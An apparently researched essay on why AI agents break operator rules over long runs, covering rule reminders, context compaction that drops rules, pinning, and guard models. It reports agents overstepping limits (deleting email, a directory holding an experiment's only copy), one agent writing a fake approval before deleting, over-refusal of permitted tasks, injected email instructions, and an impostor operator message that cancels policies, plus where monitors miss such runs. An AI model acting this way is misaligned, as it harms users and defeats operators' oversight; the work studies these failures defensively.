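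No method removed the drift completely. The 87% may overstate how well the specific corrections work, because the model that wrote them received the judges' ratings on the same questions the researchers used to measure success. Still, telling an agent what it is getting wrong plausibly works better than repeating everything it should do. For the office assistant, that would mean telling it that its last email went to an outside address, rather than giving it the company handbook again.

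A reminder can't help much if the model has been led to treat the rule as inapplicable, as with task injection in AgentLAB. A reminder also leaves earlier violations in the context, where they can still serve as examples.

There is no good general figure for how often to restate a rule. Gamage recommends at least every seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and every ten for Mistral, and states in the abstract that this restores compliance, but reports no trials in which the model saw the rules again. The intervals are also based on when compliance with the bullet-point rule falls below 50%. With the extra tools in its context, Mistral was already breaking that rule in half of its reports at turn 5, so waiting ten turns to restate it would be too late.

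Leins and colleagues also found no evidence that waiting for signs of drift worked better than a fixed schedule of three reminders. If a rule covers one type of action, the reminder can appear whenever the agent takes that action. OpenDev, the coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), receives short reminders just before decisions where it tends to go wrong. Its developers found that the model obeyed these reminders more often when they arrived as user messages than as system messages. The office assistant could get a reminder each time it drafts an email, however many steps have passed since the last one.

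Short reminders use very little space. A 47-token rule, repeated every ten steps for 200 steps, adds 940 tokens to a run that would otherwise reach about 350,000. Repeating a 500-token system prompt at every step would add 100,000 tokens if the harness kept all the copies, making the context nearly 30% longer.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B keep a simple ledger for 400 steps, with a counter and a rule for marking duplicate records. When the full rules appeared before every step, the model started making mistakes about duplicates within 25 steps in all eight runs. Irrelevant text before every step broke the counter in 20 of 20 runs, although the counter never failed without that text. Reminding the model of the counter's correct value helped. After Serval planted a wrong value, the model returned to the right one within two steps in every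 run with the reminder, but never recovered without it. The model was small and had thinking turned off, but the results show that adding text to help an agent can also cause errors.

Mittal found a similar trade-off in single responses. A prominent rule with a reminder at the end brought compliance to between 90% and 100%, but o4-mini then solved only 27% of sets of three arithmetic problems, compared with 93% of single problems without a formatting rule. The accuracy comparison is imperfect because three problems are harder than one. The compliance comparison is also imperfect because the version with the reminder left out a writing task from the original prompt, which probably made the rule easier to follow.

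An operator can also enforce some rules without relying on the model to follow them. In *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026), software outside the conversation stores the position of an obstacle and checks the planned route before the robot's arm moves. A harness could check the recipient of every email in the same way. Rules that depend on judgement, such as not revealing more than a colleague needs to know, are harder to turn into a check, so reminders are still useful for them. For both checks and reminders, the harness needs its own copy of the rule, stored outside the model's context.

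## When the harness summarises the context and drops a rule

During compaction, a harness replaces older text with a summary, and any rule the summary omits is lost unless the harness keeps a separate copy. If the summary leaves out the ban on outside email, the office assistant continues as if it had never been given that rule. By contrast, a rule that loses influence as new text accumulates is still in the context for the model to read.

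### What harnesses ask a summary to keep

Harnesses usually summarise the context when it reaches a set number of tokens. Anthropic's *Compaction*, the documentation for a feature of its API, gives a default of 150,000 tokens, which a run growing by 1,750 tokens per step would reach after about 85 steps. Inspect, evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute, summarises by default when the context window is 90% full, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*.

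In its default prompt, Anthropic tells the model to write a summary that will let it continue the task, including "the state, next steps, learnings etc." The prompt does not mention rules. A ban on outside email is not a record of progress, and the assistant can mark up the next clause without it. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, suggest that a model keeps what it needs to continue, but it needs the rules only to continue correctly. Text from outside sources can also make a summary more likely to leave out a rule.

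Summaries also have limited space. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Context Compaction* that summaries ran to between about 300 and 860 tokens whether the original had 10,000 tokens or 100,000. In transcripts of a tool-using agent, the best open-weight summariser kept about 90% of the user's standing instructions from the shorter contexts but only 36% from the longer ones. The 36% rose to 80% when the instruction came in the last user message instead of the first, but company rules normally come at the beginning.

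### Governance Decay

Chen's *Governance Decay* tests seven models on nine tasks, each of which puts a stretch of harmless work between a rule and a request that would break it. The agent has to respond to the request with one tool call, and a program checks whether that call breaks the rule, for example by including a recipient outside the company's domain. Each model did each task three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes.

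No model broke a rule that was in view. After one compaction, they did so in 30% of episodes.

| Model | Violations with no rule stated | Violations after one compaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 30% |

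Chen concludes from the DeepSeek and Kimi figures that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it. The evidence for this is weak, since DeepSeek's gap is 16 of 27 episodes against 10 of 27. The main effect is much better supported. In a larger run with five of the models, violations rose by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43).

A separate model then judged whether each summary still contained the rule. The agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where it had survived and in 38% of the 315 where it had not, which is not far below the 47% for agents that never had a rule. These totals include episodes with hostile text in the history. Survival was hard to judge. Three further judge models agreed with one another in only 62% to 83% of cases, and one marked every rule as missing. A majority vote among the three still gave almost the same result, with agents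 breaking the rule in 0% of episodes where it had survived and 40% where it had not.

### The summary or the agent

Summaries that drop a rule may be worse in other ways too, so Chen also tested the effect of putting the rule back. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out, and never when the same summary included it. Only the rule had changed, so its absence caused the violations. Text length is unlikely to explain them, since GLM-5.1 had also kept to the rule in a long, uncompacted history.

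Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it, using the five company policies and 15 episodes per pairing.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe in the main test because its summaries keep the rule. When it acted on DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule about half the time. Chen attributes the violations to the summariser and not the agent, but the agent matters too, since the top row shows that Claude broke the rule far less often than DeepSeek did when both were given DeepSeek's summaries.

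The surrounding software also affects how often a model breaks the rules. GLM-5.1 broke them in 14 of 20 episodes with LangMem, a widely available summarising component, although its summaries had protected it in Chen's own harness.

### Company policies and trained norms

Violations of the ban on outside email rose 62 percentage points after compaction, one of the largest increases for any rule. Across the five company policies, violations rose by between 33 and 67 points. Across the four norms that models learn in training, they rose 14 points for deleting a production database, 10 for reading a secret key, and not at all for disclosing a social security number or switching off audit logs. Models can follow the trained norms without a reminder, but the company policies appear only in the context.

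A safety test built around obviously harmful requests would therefore miss most of this problem.

### How far the result carries over

Chen's figures come from a single-author study of simulated tasks, in which every episode ends with a request to do something the rule forbids. The 30% is therefore the chance of a violation after such a request, and a real run may never contain one.

The summaries were also unusually short. When Chen allowed 300 words, the summaries kept 88% of the rules and the agents broke them 7% of the time. At 15 words, the summaries kept 23% and the agents broke the rules 28% of the time. But the histories were only thousands of tokens long, and Wang and colleagues found that longer ones lose more. The short summaries and short histories bias the estimate in opposite directions, so testing at realistic lengths is more useful than trying to correct it.

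Wang and colleagues based one such test on a reported incident. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, said the agent OpenClaw had started deleting her email although she had told it to confirm before acting. The deletions reportedly began after a compaction. In the experiment, gpt-oss-120b went through an inbox of 460 emails to suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The harness compacted the context at 100,000 tokens, and a scripted user then told the agent to continue.

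The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. The 100 sessions came from 20 summaries, each continued five times, and only five of the summaries had kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary lacked the instruction (37%) and in two of the 25 whose summary kept it (8%), which is close to Chen's split.

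Repeating the instruction straight after compaction lowered the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the remaining failures, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. The summary may also have contributed, because in at least one session it had changed a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional mail, an error that repeating the instruction doesn't correct.

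Across a wider set of long transcripts, the compaction methods that Wang and colleagues tested kept 17% of standing instructions on average. Results varied widely, and the average includes two methods that write no summary and kept almost nothing. GPT-5.4-mini, using a prompt with a section for constraints and preferences, kept 88% in tool-use transcripts and 98% in research transcripts, but only 7% in chats that the researchers made by joining many separate conversations. With Anthropic's default prompt, the same model kept 54%, 26% and 28% in those three settings, respectively. The office assistant's work is more like the first two settings, where a good summariser with a suitable prompt did well.

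Summaries can omit rules even when the model is asked to include them. Salle and colleagues ran current coding agents on ProgramBench, in which an agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The task sets three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and an original implementation. Although the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.8, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7.

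The cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so losing a rule does not explain it. Salle and colleagues point out that cheating could instead cause the loss, since an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to write it down.

The losses they report from real use are smaller. In 44 sessions between people and a coding agent, the next summary kept 81% of the users' constraints. It lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, compared with 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. These losses would not show up in benchmark scores, because an agent can reread its files to find out what it was building. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, changing the number of tokens that triggered compaction made no measurable difference to task scores.

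### Repeated compaction

Each new summary draws on the previous one, so a rule lost once normally stays lost. Chen found that violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction. On ProgramBench, the average number of missing rules rose from 0.9 in the first summary to 1.9 in the tenth. Part of the ProgramBench increase may come from the mix of models, since the GPT models compacted far more often than Opus and so probably produced most of the later summaries.

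This does not meet the definition of compounding used here, although both papers call it that. The assistant could lose its rule at step 85 without having broken it, and from then on be more likely to break it at each request from an outsider. The harness, not an earlier deviation, would have raised that risk. In the two-state model, though, losing the rule severely reduces the chance of recovery, because the agent can no longer reread the rule and notice that it is off track.

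### System messages, memory and tool output

Chen put the same policy in four places before compacting the context. Violations rose by 50 points when the policy was a standing instruction from the user, by 45 when it was a memory entry and by 33 when it was in a tool's output. They did not rise when it was in the system message, but only because the harness didn't summarise that message.

Several current harnesses work this way. Microsoft's *Compaction*, the documentation for its Agent Framework, states that every strategy preserves system messages but may drop or condense older user and tool messages. Microsoft also recommends using a smaller, cheaper model to write the summaries. Given Chen's results, the choice of model affects safety as well as cost, but a larger model may not be safer. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the small Gemma 4 E4B kept more instructions than the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B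 in two of three settings.

Whether a saved memory survives compaction depends on how the harness handles it. According to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the coding agent Claude Code reloads its system prompt, the project's main instruction file and its saved memory after a compaction. Chen's memory entry, by contrast, was part of the message history, so the summary replaced it. Claude Code still loses rules that apply only to certain files, because these enter the message history when the agent opens a matching file, and compaction summarises them away. Anthropic advises users to move any rule that must persist into the main instruction file.

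Keeping the latest messages word for word, an option described in Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, doesn't protect a rule from the start of a run. In Chen's comparison of methods, keeping only recent messages led to violations in 38% of episodes, and a method that also kept the oldest turn led to no violations.

### Pinning the rule

For rules that arrive outside the system message, Chen proposes pinning. The harness copies the rule into a buffer that compaction does not alter, inserts it word for word after every summary and checks that it is still there. Violations returned to 0% in all seven models. Pinning adds about 47 tokens per compaction, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. It also didn't make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague, compared with 90% when the rule was simply left in the full history.

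Pinning fails when something leads the model to treat the rule as cancelled. Violations rose from 0% to 17% when a message in the recent context posed as an operator's update and claimed to cancel the pinned policies. The rate was 10% when the rule was labelled as one that no conversation or tool output could override, but with 60 episodes per condition, that difference could be chance. Chen argues that this happens because a model cannot reliably tell a real operator's message from an impostor's when both are text in the same context, so genuine updates need a separate channel. A recipient check in the harness would avoid this problem, because it doesn't depend on whether the model treats the rule as cancelled.

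Someone also has to decide which rules to pin, and each rule has to be explicit enough to quote. Wang and colleagues automated the selection with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which reads each user message, picks out lasting instructions and adds them to a list that the harness appends after compaction. The list captured 90–95% of the instructions. On two-option questions about what the agent should do next, compliant answers rose from about 54%, close to chance, to 93–96%.

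The small model collects instructions only from the user's messages, so it would miss a ban that the office assistant found in a policy document. Extending it to tool results would include the ban but might also preserve a sentence planted by a supplier in every later context. Wang and colleagues also don't describe a step for removing an instruction. If the manager later approves the deletions, the instruction to wait will still be on the list.

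## Measuring and interrupting failures over whole runs

A harness that checked the recipient of every email would enforce the office assistant's rule, but some failures result from several actions combined. Suppose the assistant saves a draft contract in a project folder at step 20. At step 60, it gives the outside lawyer access to the folder to collect an invoice, which also lets the lawyer read the draft. A judge (a model or program that decides whether behaviour is safe) would pass both steps if it saw them one at a time, because filing a draft and sharing an invoice are both routine.

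### What a judge needs to see

To catch this failure, a judge has to check what earlier steps put in the folder, and may also need to check which permissions still apply. In some *BLINDSPOT* scenarios, an approval to share a confidential file has expired by the time the agent relies on it. The final request can look the same as one that was acceptable ten turns earlier.

The agent's own account is not enough either, because the agent may say it shared a file when the tool call failed, or reply cautiously after a call that worked. *BLINDSPOT* uses a program to check the recorded actions and permissions, model judges to interpret what the program can't settle, and human reviewers for unclear cases. A judge that read only the agent's final response missed 22% of the unsafe runs. The program alone missed 7%, and the program and model judges together missed 3%. These figures are biased towards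 the combined method because the benchmark's final labels come largely from the same checks.

Showing a judge the whole run helps only if the judge can recognize unsafe behavior. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,000 complete runs, about half of them unsafe. In some of the unsafe runs, a risk took effect only several turns after it first appeared. LlamaGuard3-8B, which developers use to screen chats for harmful content, caught 3.8% of the unsafe runs, and Qwen3-Guard caught 0.4%. GPT-5.4 caught 87%, but only 68.5% of the runs it flagged were unsafe, which implies false alarms on about 40% of the safe runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 74% of the unsafe runs and raised false alarms on about 23% of the safe ones. Newer models may do better, but the tradeoff between missed failures and false alarms applies to every judge discussed below.

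### BLINDSPOT: failures after safe early turns

*BLINDSPOT* tests 13 models in more than 2,500 runs, which average 14.7 turns. A turn is one message from a simulated user and the agent's response, including any tool calls. The 35 scenarios cover areas such as finance, software operations and office work, and the benchmark combines them with 22 types of attack. Each run has one of five outcomes:

- In a safe completion, the agent finishes a permitted task without doing anything prohibited.
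- In a correct refusal, it declines or blocks a prohibited action.
- In an unsafe completion, it carries out or enables a prohibited action.
- In an over-refusal, it declines something the rules allow.
- In an indeterminate run, a technical failure prevents any conclusion.

The table shows results for six of the models. The first four columns give the share of attacked runs that ended in an unsafe completion when the researchers allowed one, four or eight turns, or the full length. The last two columns cover harmless tasks.

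| Model | Unsafe, 1 turn | Unsafe, 4 turns | Unsafe, 8 turns | Unsafe, full run | Harmless tasks completed | Harmless tasks refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 94% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 72% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 5% | 8% | 12% | 89% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% | 17% | 22% | 84% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 24% | 33% | 41% | 69% | 30% |
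| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 35% | 47% | 58% | 61% | 33% |

A short test would miss many of these failures. The totals could come from risk accumulating over many turns, even if the risk per turn doesn't grow. GPT-4o failed in 5% of runs on the first turn. Among the runs that were still safe, its risk was then about 2% per turn up to turn 8 and about 1% after that. The risk per turn also fell in the other weak models and stayed roughly level in Claude Opus 4.6.

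When some scenarios are much more dangerous than others, as they are here, a falling average can hide a rising risk within individual runs. GPT-4o failed in 23% of scenario-attack pairs in a single run, and at least once in 51% of them over ten runs. If every pair had carried the same 23% risk, the ten-run figure would have been about 93%, so most of the risk must come from a limited set of pairs.

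The paper's evidence for delayed failure is the timing of only 16 unsafe runs. None failed in the first four turns, half had failed by turn 11, and the last failed at turn 19. These runs don't seem typical, since half of GPT-4o's failures in the table occurred within four turns. The design of the attacks also causes some of the delay. In one template, the simulated user makes only legitimate requests at first, then introduces urgency or claims of approval, and only later asks for the prohibited action.

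The simulated user also adapts to the agent's replies. When it could not see them, it got an unsafe completion from GPT-4o in 11% of runs, half the usual rate. This adaptation may explain why some refusals did not last. Of the runs in which GPT-4o first refused, 27% later produced an unsafe completion, compared with 60% for Mistral Large 3. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 5%, but the results for the strongest models are inconsistent. By one count, 4% of Sol's attacked runs went from refusal to unsafe completion, although only 2% of its attacked runs ended in an unsafe completion.

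An agent that refuses and then gives in under pressure has taken a safe step followed by an unsafe one, which isn't compounding as defined here. *BLINDSPOT* could hardly detect compounding, because its scenario and attack templates end a run once the prohibited action has succeeded. The results therefore show that agents can fail late in a run, but not whether one violation makes the next more likely.

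### Finding the step where a run goes wrong

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. The software and computer-use runs also had labels for every other step, which makes it possible to follow an agent past its first mistake. A step counted as wrong only if it changed something, was a bad decision given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from a solution.

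In software work, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. These differences are associations in finished logs and don't prove compounding, though they look very much like it. A difficult task can cause both errors, and one bad decision can make several steps wrong.

Part of the jump could come from mixing tasks with different error rates. If a tenth of the software runs had a 40% error rate at every step and the rest had none, the two percentages would be about the same as those observed. The real mixture must be less extreme, because annotators found errors in 259 of the 565 software runs. The copied-run experiment proposed for the office assistant's email would be a better test.

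Even if the whole jump were causal, it would add fewer wrong steps than its size suggests. Across all the software runs, 4.3% of steps were wrong, compared with an expected 3.0% if an error never raised the risk of another. The total stayed low because agents usually took a correct step straight after a wrong one. They did so less often in computer use, where 10.9% of steps were wrong, compared with an expected 5.3% without the added risk.

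A correct next step doesn't necessarily undo the effects of a mistake, though. Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered only if the agent eventually solves the task. Agents recovered from a first mistake in 72% of software runs and 19% of computer-use runs. They attribute the difference to feedback, since a failing software test points to an error and a passing one confirms the fix. Acknowledging the error in its reasoning made almost no difference to whether an agent recovered. The recovery rate in software runs was 76% with or without acknowledgement, and in computer-use runs it was 18% with acknowledgement and 16% without. So a guard that only alerts an agent to its mistake may not be enough for the run to recover.

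### Unsafe actions on steps that looked correct

A separate audit of the same runs found 65 unsafe actions, mostly overwritten files, deleted data and destroyed databases. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In one run that counted as a success, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

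Rahman and colleagues write that many of these actions came late in long runs, as the context filled up and agents cleared files to keep going. They don't report how the 65 actions were spread over the steps or whether runs with an earlier mistake were more likely to contain such an action. In the disk-space example, the pressure came from a shortage that could have arisen without any earlier deviation. Long runs use more storage and other resources, so dangerous shortcuts could become more common late in a run even if agents never imitated their own errors.

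The annotators had marked 54% of the unsafe actions as correct steps. For example, deleting a directory can sensibly free up space for a task and still destroy something valuable. Because these actions were not task errors, they limit how far the strong pattern in task errors applies to safety. The audit's results also depended heavily on which of two models did the judging. The number of runs that solved their task but also contained an irreversible, destructive action ranged from 3 to 14.

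Current models are not good at finding the first mistake on their own. The best of six judges identified the exact step where it occurred in 27% of failed software runs and 32% of failed computer-use runs. GPT-5.5 came within three steps in about half of the software runs, which might be close enough for a human reviewer but not for an automatic system that has to undo the right action.

Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to judge each step, and used it to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. This raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, from 82% to 90%. But because Scout chooses after the attempts finish, it can't prevent harm during the ones it rejects. If one of the office assistant's rejected attempts had emailed the contract, the lawyer would still have received it. The method is therefore safest when every attempt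 runs in an isolated copy of the environment.

### TRACE: compressing the evidence from a run

A guard is a judge that can stop an agent. In a long run, it can miss a few important details among many harmless ones. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a model that condenses the complete run into 16 vectors, or lists of numbers. The model learns which details to keep by training on runs labelled safe or unsafe. A second model then reads the vectors together with the original run, where it can find details that the compression lost, and estimates the probability that the run is unsafe.

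In one test with a 4-billion-parameter model, *TRACE* caught 77% of unsafe runs, and 91% of the runs it flagged were unsafe. The reported percentages correspond to catching 116 of 150 unsafe runs and wrongly flagging 12 of 209 safe ones, or about 6%. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same model caught 58% of unsafe runs.

*TRACE* has difficulty accounting for who requested an action. In one run, a user asked an agent to read an email, and the agent followed an instruction in it to send the user's flight details to another address. *TRACE* judged the run safe, even though the instruction came from the email rather than the user. It also wrongly flagged a user's request for an automation that would switch off their home alarm whenever their phone joined the Wi-Fi. There, the user's authority should have outweighed the worrying phrase.

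On a separate set of long documents, *TRACE*'s safety score fell only from about 79% to 76% as the context grew to over 8,000 words, while the score of a guard that kept a running memory fell from 78% to 55%. But the paragraphs were sorted with the most relevant first, which doesn't happen in a real run. Also, 8,000 words is only roughly 11,000 tokens, while the median model call in *TraceLab* had about 119,000 tokens of earlier text.

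Hong and colleagues tested *TRACE* on records of runs and did not use it to stop a live agent. To stop one, *TRACE* would have to compress and judge the run again as new steps arrived, which they leave to future work.

### JANUS: forecasting the next actions

A guard that works during a run has to decide before the harmful action happens. Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to forecast what an agent will do next and then judge whether to stop it. Their example concerns an agent that has set up software to calculate the lighting for a video game. That software needs version R580 of the driver for the computer's graphics card. Later, the user wants to train an AI model on the same machine, and the agent plans to install version R590. The guard reaches its decision as follows:

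1. It receives the user's request and the record of the run so far, including the earlier lighting setup and the planned installation.
2. It writes a short forecast. In this case, the agent installs R590, a component that the lighting software needs stops working, and the earlier setup breaks.
3. It reads the request and the record again, now with the forecast, and chooses one of three labels: safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Its instructions warn that the forecast may be wrong and tell it to check the forecast against the record.
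4. It chooses "unsafe", so the harness blocks the installation. If it had chosen "potentially unsafe", the agent could have gone ahead.

A judge that saw only the command to install a newer driver would have had little reason to object.

Xiong and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the agent and compared their guard with several other guards. The table gives results from three of the four benchmarks they used. LPS-Bench tests whether agents foresee the delayed consequences of their plans.

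| Guard | Harmless *AgentDojo* tasks completed | *AgentDojo* attacks that succeeded | *AgentLAB* attacks that succeeded | LPS-Bench failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.0% | 16.6% | 28.8% | 84.2% |
| *JANUS* | 68.0% | 5.4% | 8.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 58.8% | 6.8% | 14.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 68.0% | 15.1% | 22.0% | 50.0% |
| LlamaFirewall | 59.8% | 6.2% | 14.5% | 53.0% |

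The forecast seems to help. Removing it at the time of judging raised the average failure rate over these three benchmarks from 7.2% to 12.3%, and the agent completed fewer harmless tasks. Giving the guard a summary of what actually happened next lowered the failure rate only to 5.2%, so better forecasts alone would help only to a limited extent.

The guard is much less effective when it has to warn early. It cut LPS-Bench failures from 84.2% to 49.8% when given only the first quarter of each run, and to 7.5% when given everything up to the current step. Much of its success therefore comes from detecting danger shortly before the harmful action, which can still be early enough to prevent harm.

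These tests also provide little evidence about whether the guard can connect distant steps in very long runs. During training, the guard received at most 6,000 characters of the earlier record, or roughly 1,500 tokens. A single step in *TraceLab* often added more than that. If the office assistant filed the contract at step 20 and shared the folder at step 60, a guard limited to so little of the record might never receive both actions together.

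### What blocking costs

The study does not report how often *JANUS* blocks a safe action. The agent completed the same share of harmless *AgentDojo* tasks with *JANUS* as without it, so false alarms probably prevented few tasks from being completed there. Llama-Guard-3-8B reduced the share from 68.0% to 58.8%, a loss of about nine of the 97 tasks. The other benchmarks in the comparison do not measure harmless work, so it is unknown how much of it *JANUS* would prevent in exchange for its large improvement on LPS-Bench.

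Making *JANUS* stricter by changing one training setting reduced average attack success from 7.2% to 3.4%, but the agent then completed only 46.4% of the harmless tasks. An operator might accept that tradeoff for an agent that handles bank transfers but not for one that marks up contracts.

The longer a run, the more likely a guard is to interrupt it by mistake. If a guard checks every step and wrongly blocks 0.5% of safe ones, then by the accumulation formula it would interrupt about 10% of harmless 20-step runs and 63% of harmless 200-step runs. To interrupt fewer than 10% of the 200-step runs, it could wrongly block no more than about one safe step in 1,900. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster in certain tasks, so the guard would interrupt fewer runs, but some of them repeatedly.

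The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens after the guard blocks an action. In the comparison above, the step-level guards ended the run as soon as they detected unsafe behaviour, so a false alarm at step 190 would throw away 189 steps of work. If the harness instead refuses only that action and explains why, the agent can look for a permitted alternative. This preserves the earlier work but gives the agent more chances to find another unsafe route, so the guard has to keep checking.

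Test sets with equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs make false alarms look less troublesome than they would be in daily use. If ten of an operator's 1,000 runs are unsafe, a judge with the detection and false-alarm rates from the *TRACE* example would catch about eight and also flag 57 safe runs, so about seven out of every eight alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only sends the run to a human reviewer, but automatic blocking would stop far more safe runs than unsafe ones.

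If deviations persist, however, even a mediocre guard could be worth using despite this drawback. In the two-state model, an agent with a 0.5% chance of going wrong at each step and a 2% chance of recovering spends 20% of its steps off track in the long run. A guard that catches 30% of bad steps and returns the agent to normal each time raises the chance of recovery to about 31% per step and reduces the share of bad steps to 1.6%.

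This calculation optimistically assumes that the guard has an independent chance of catching a failure at every step, and that stopping an action also corrects the agent's course. A guard that passes the first email to the law firm's receptionist will probably pass the second for the same reason, and computer-use agents rarely recovered from their mistakes even when they had detected them.
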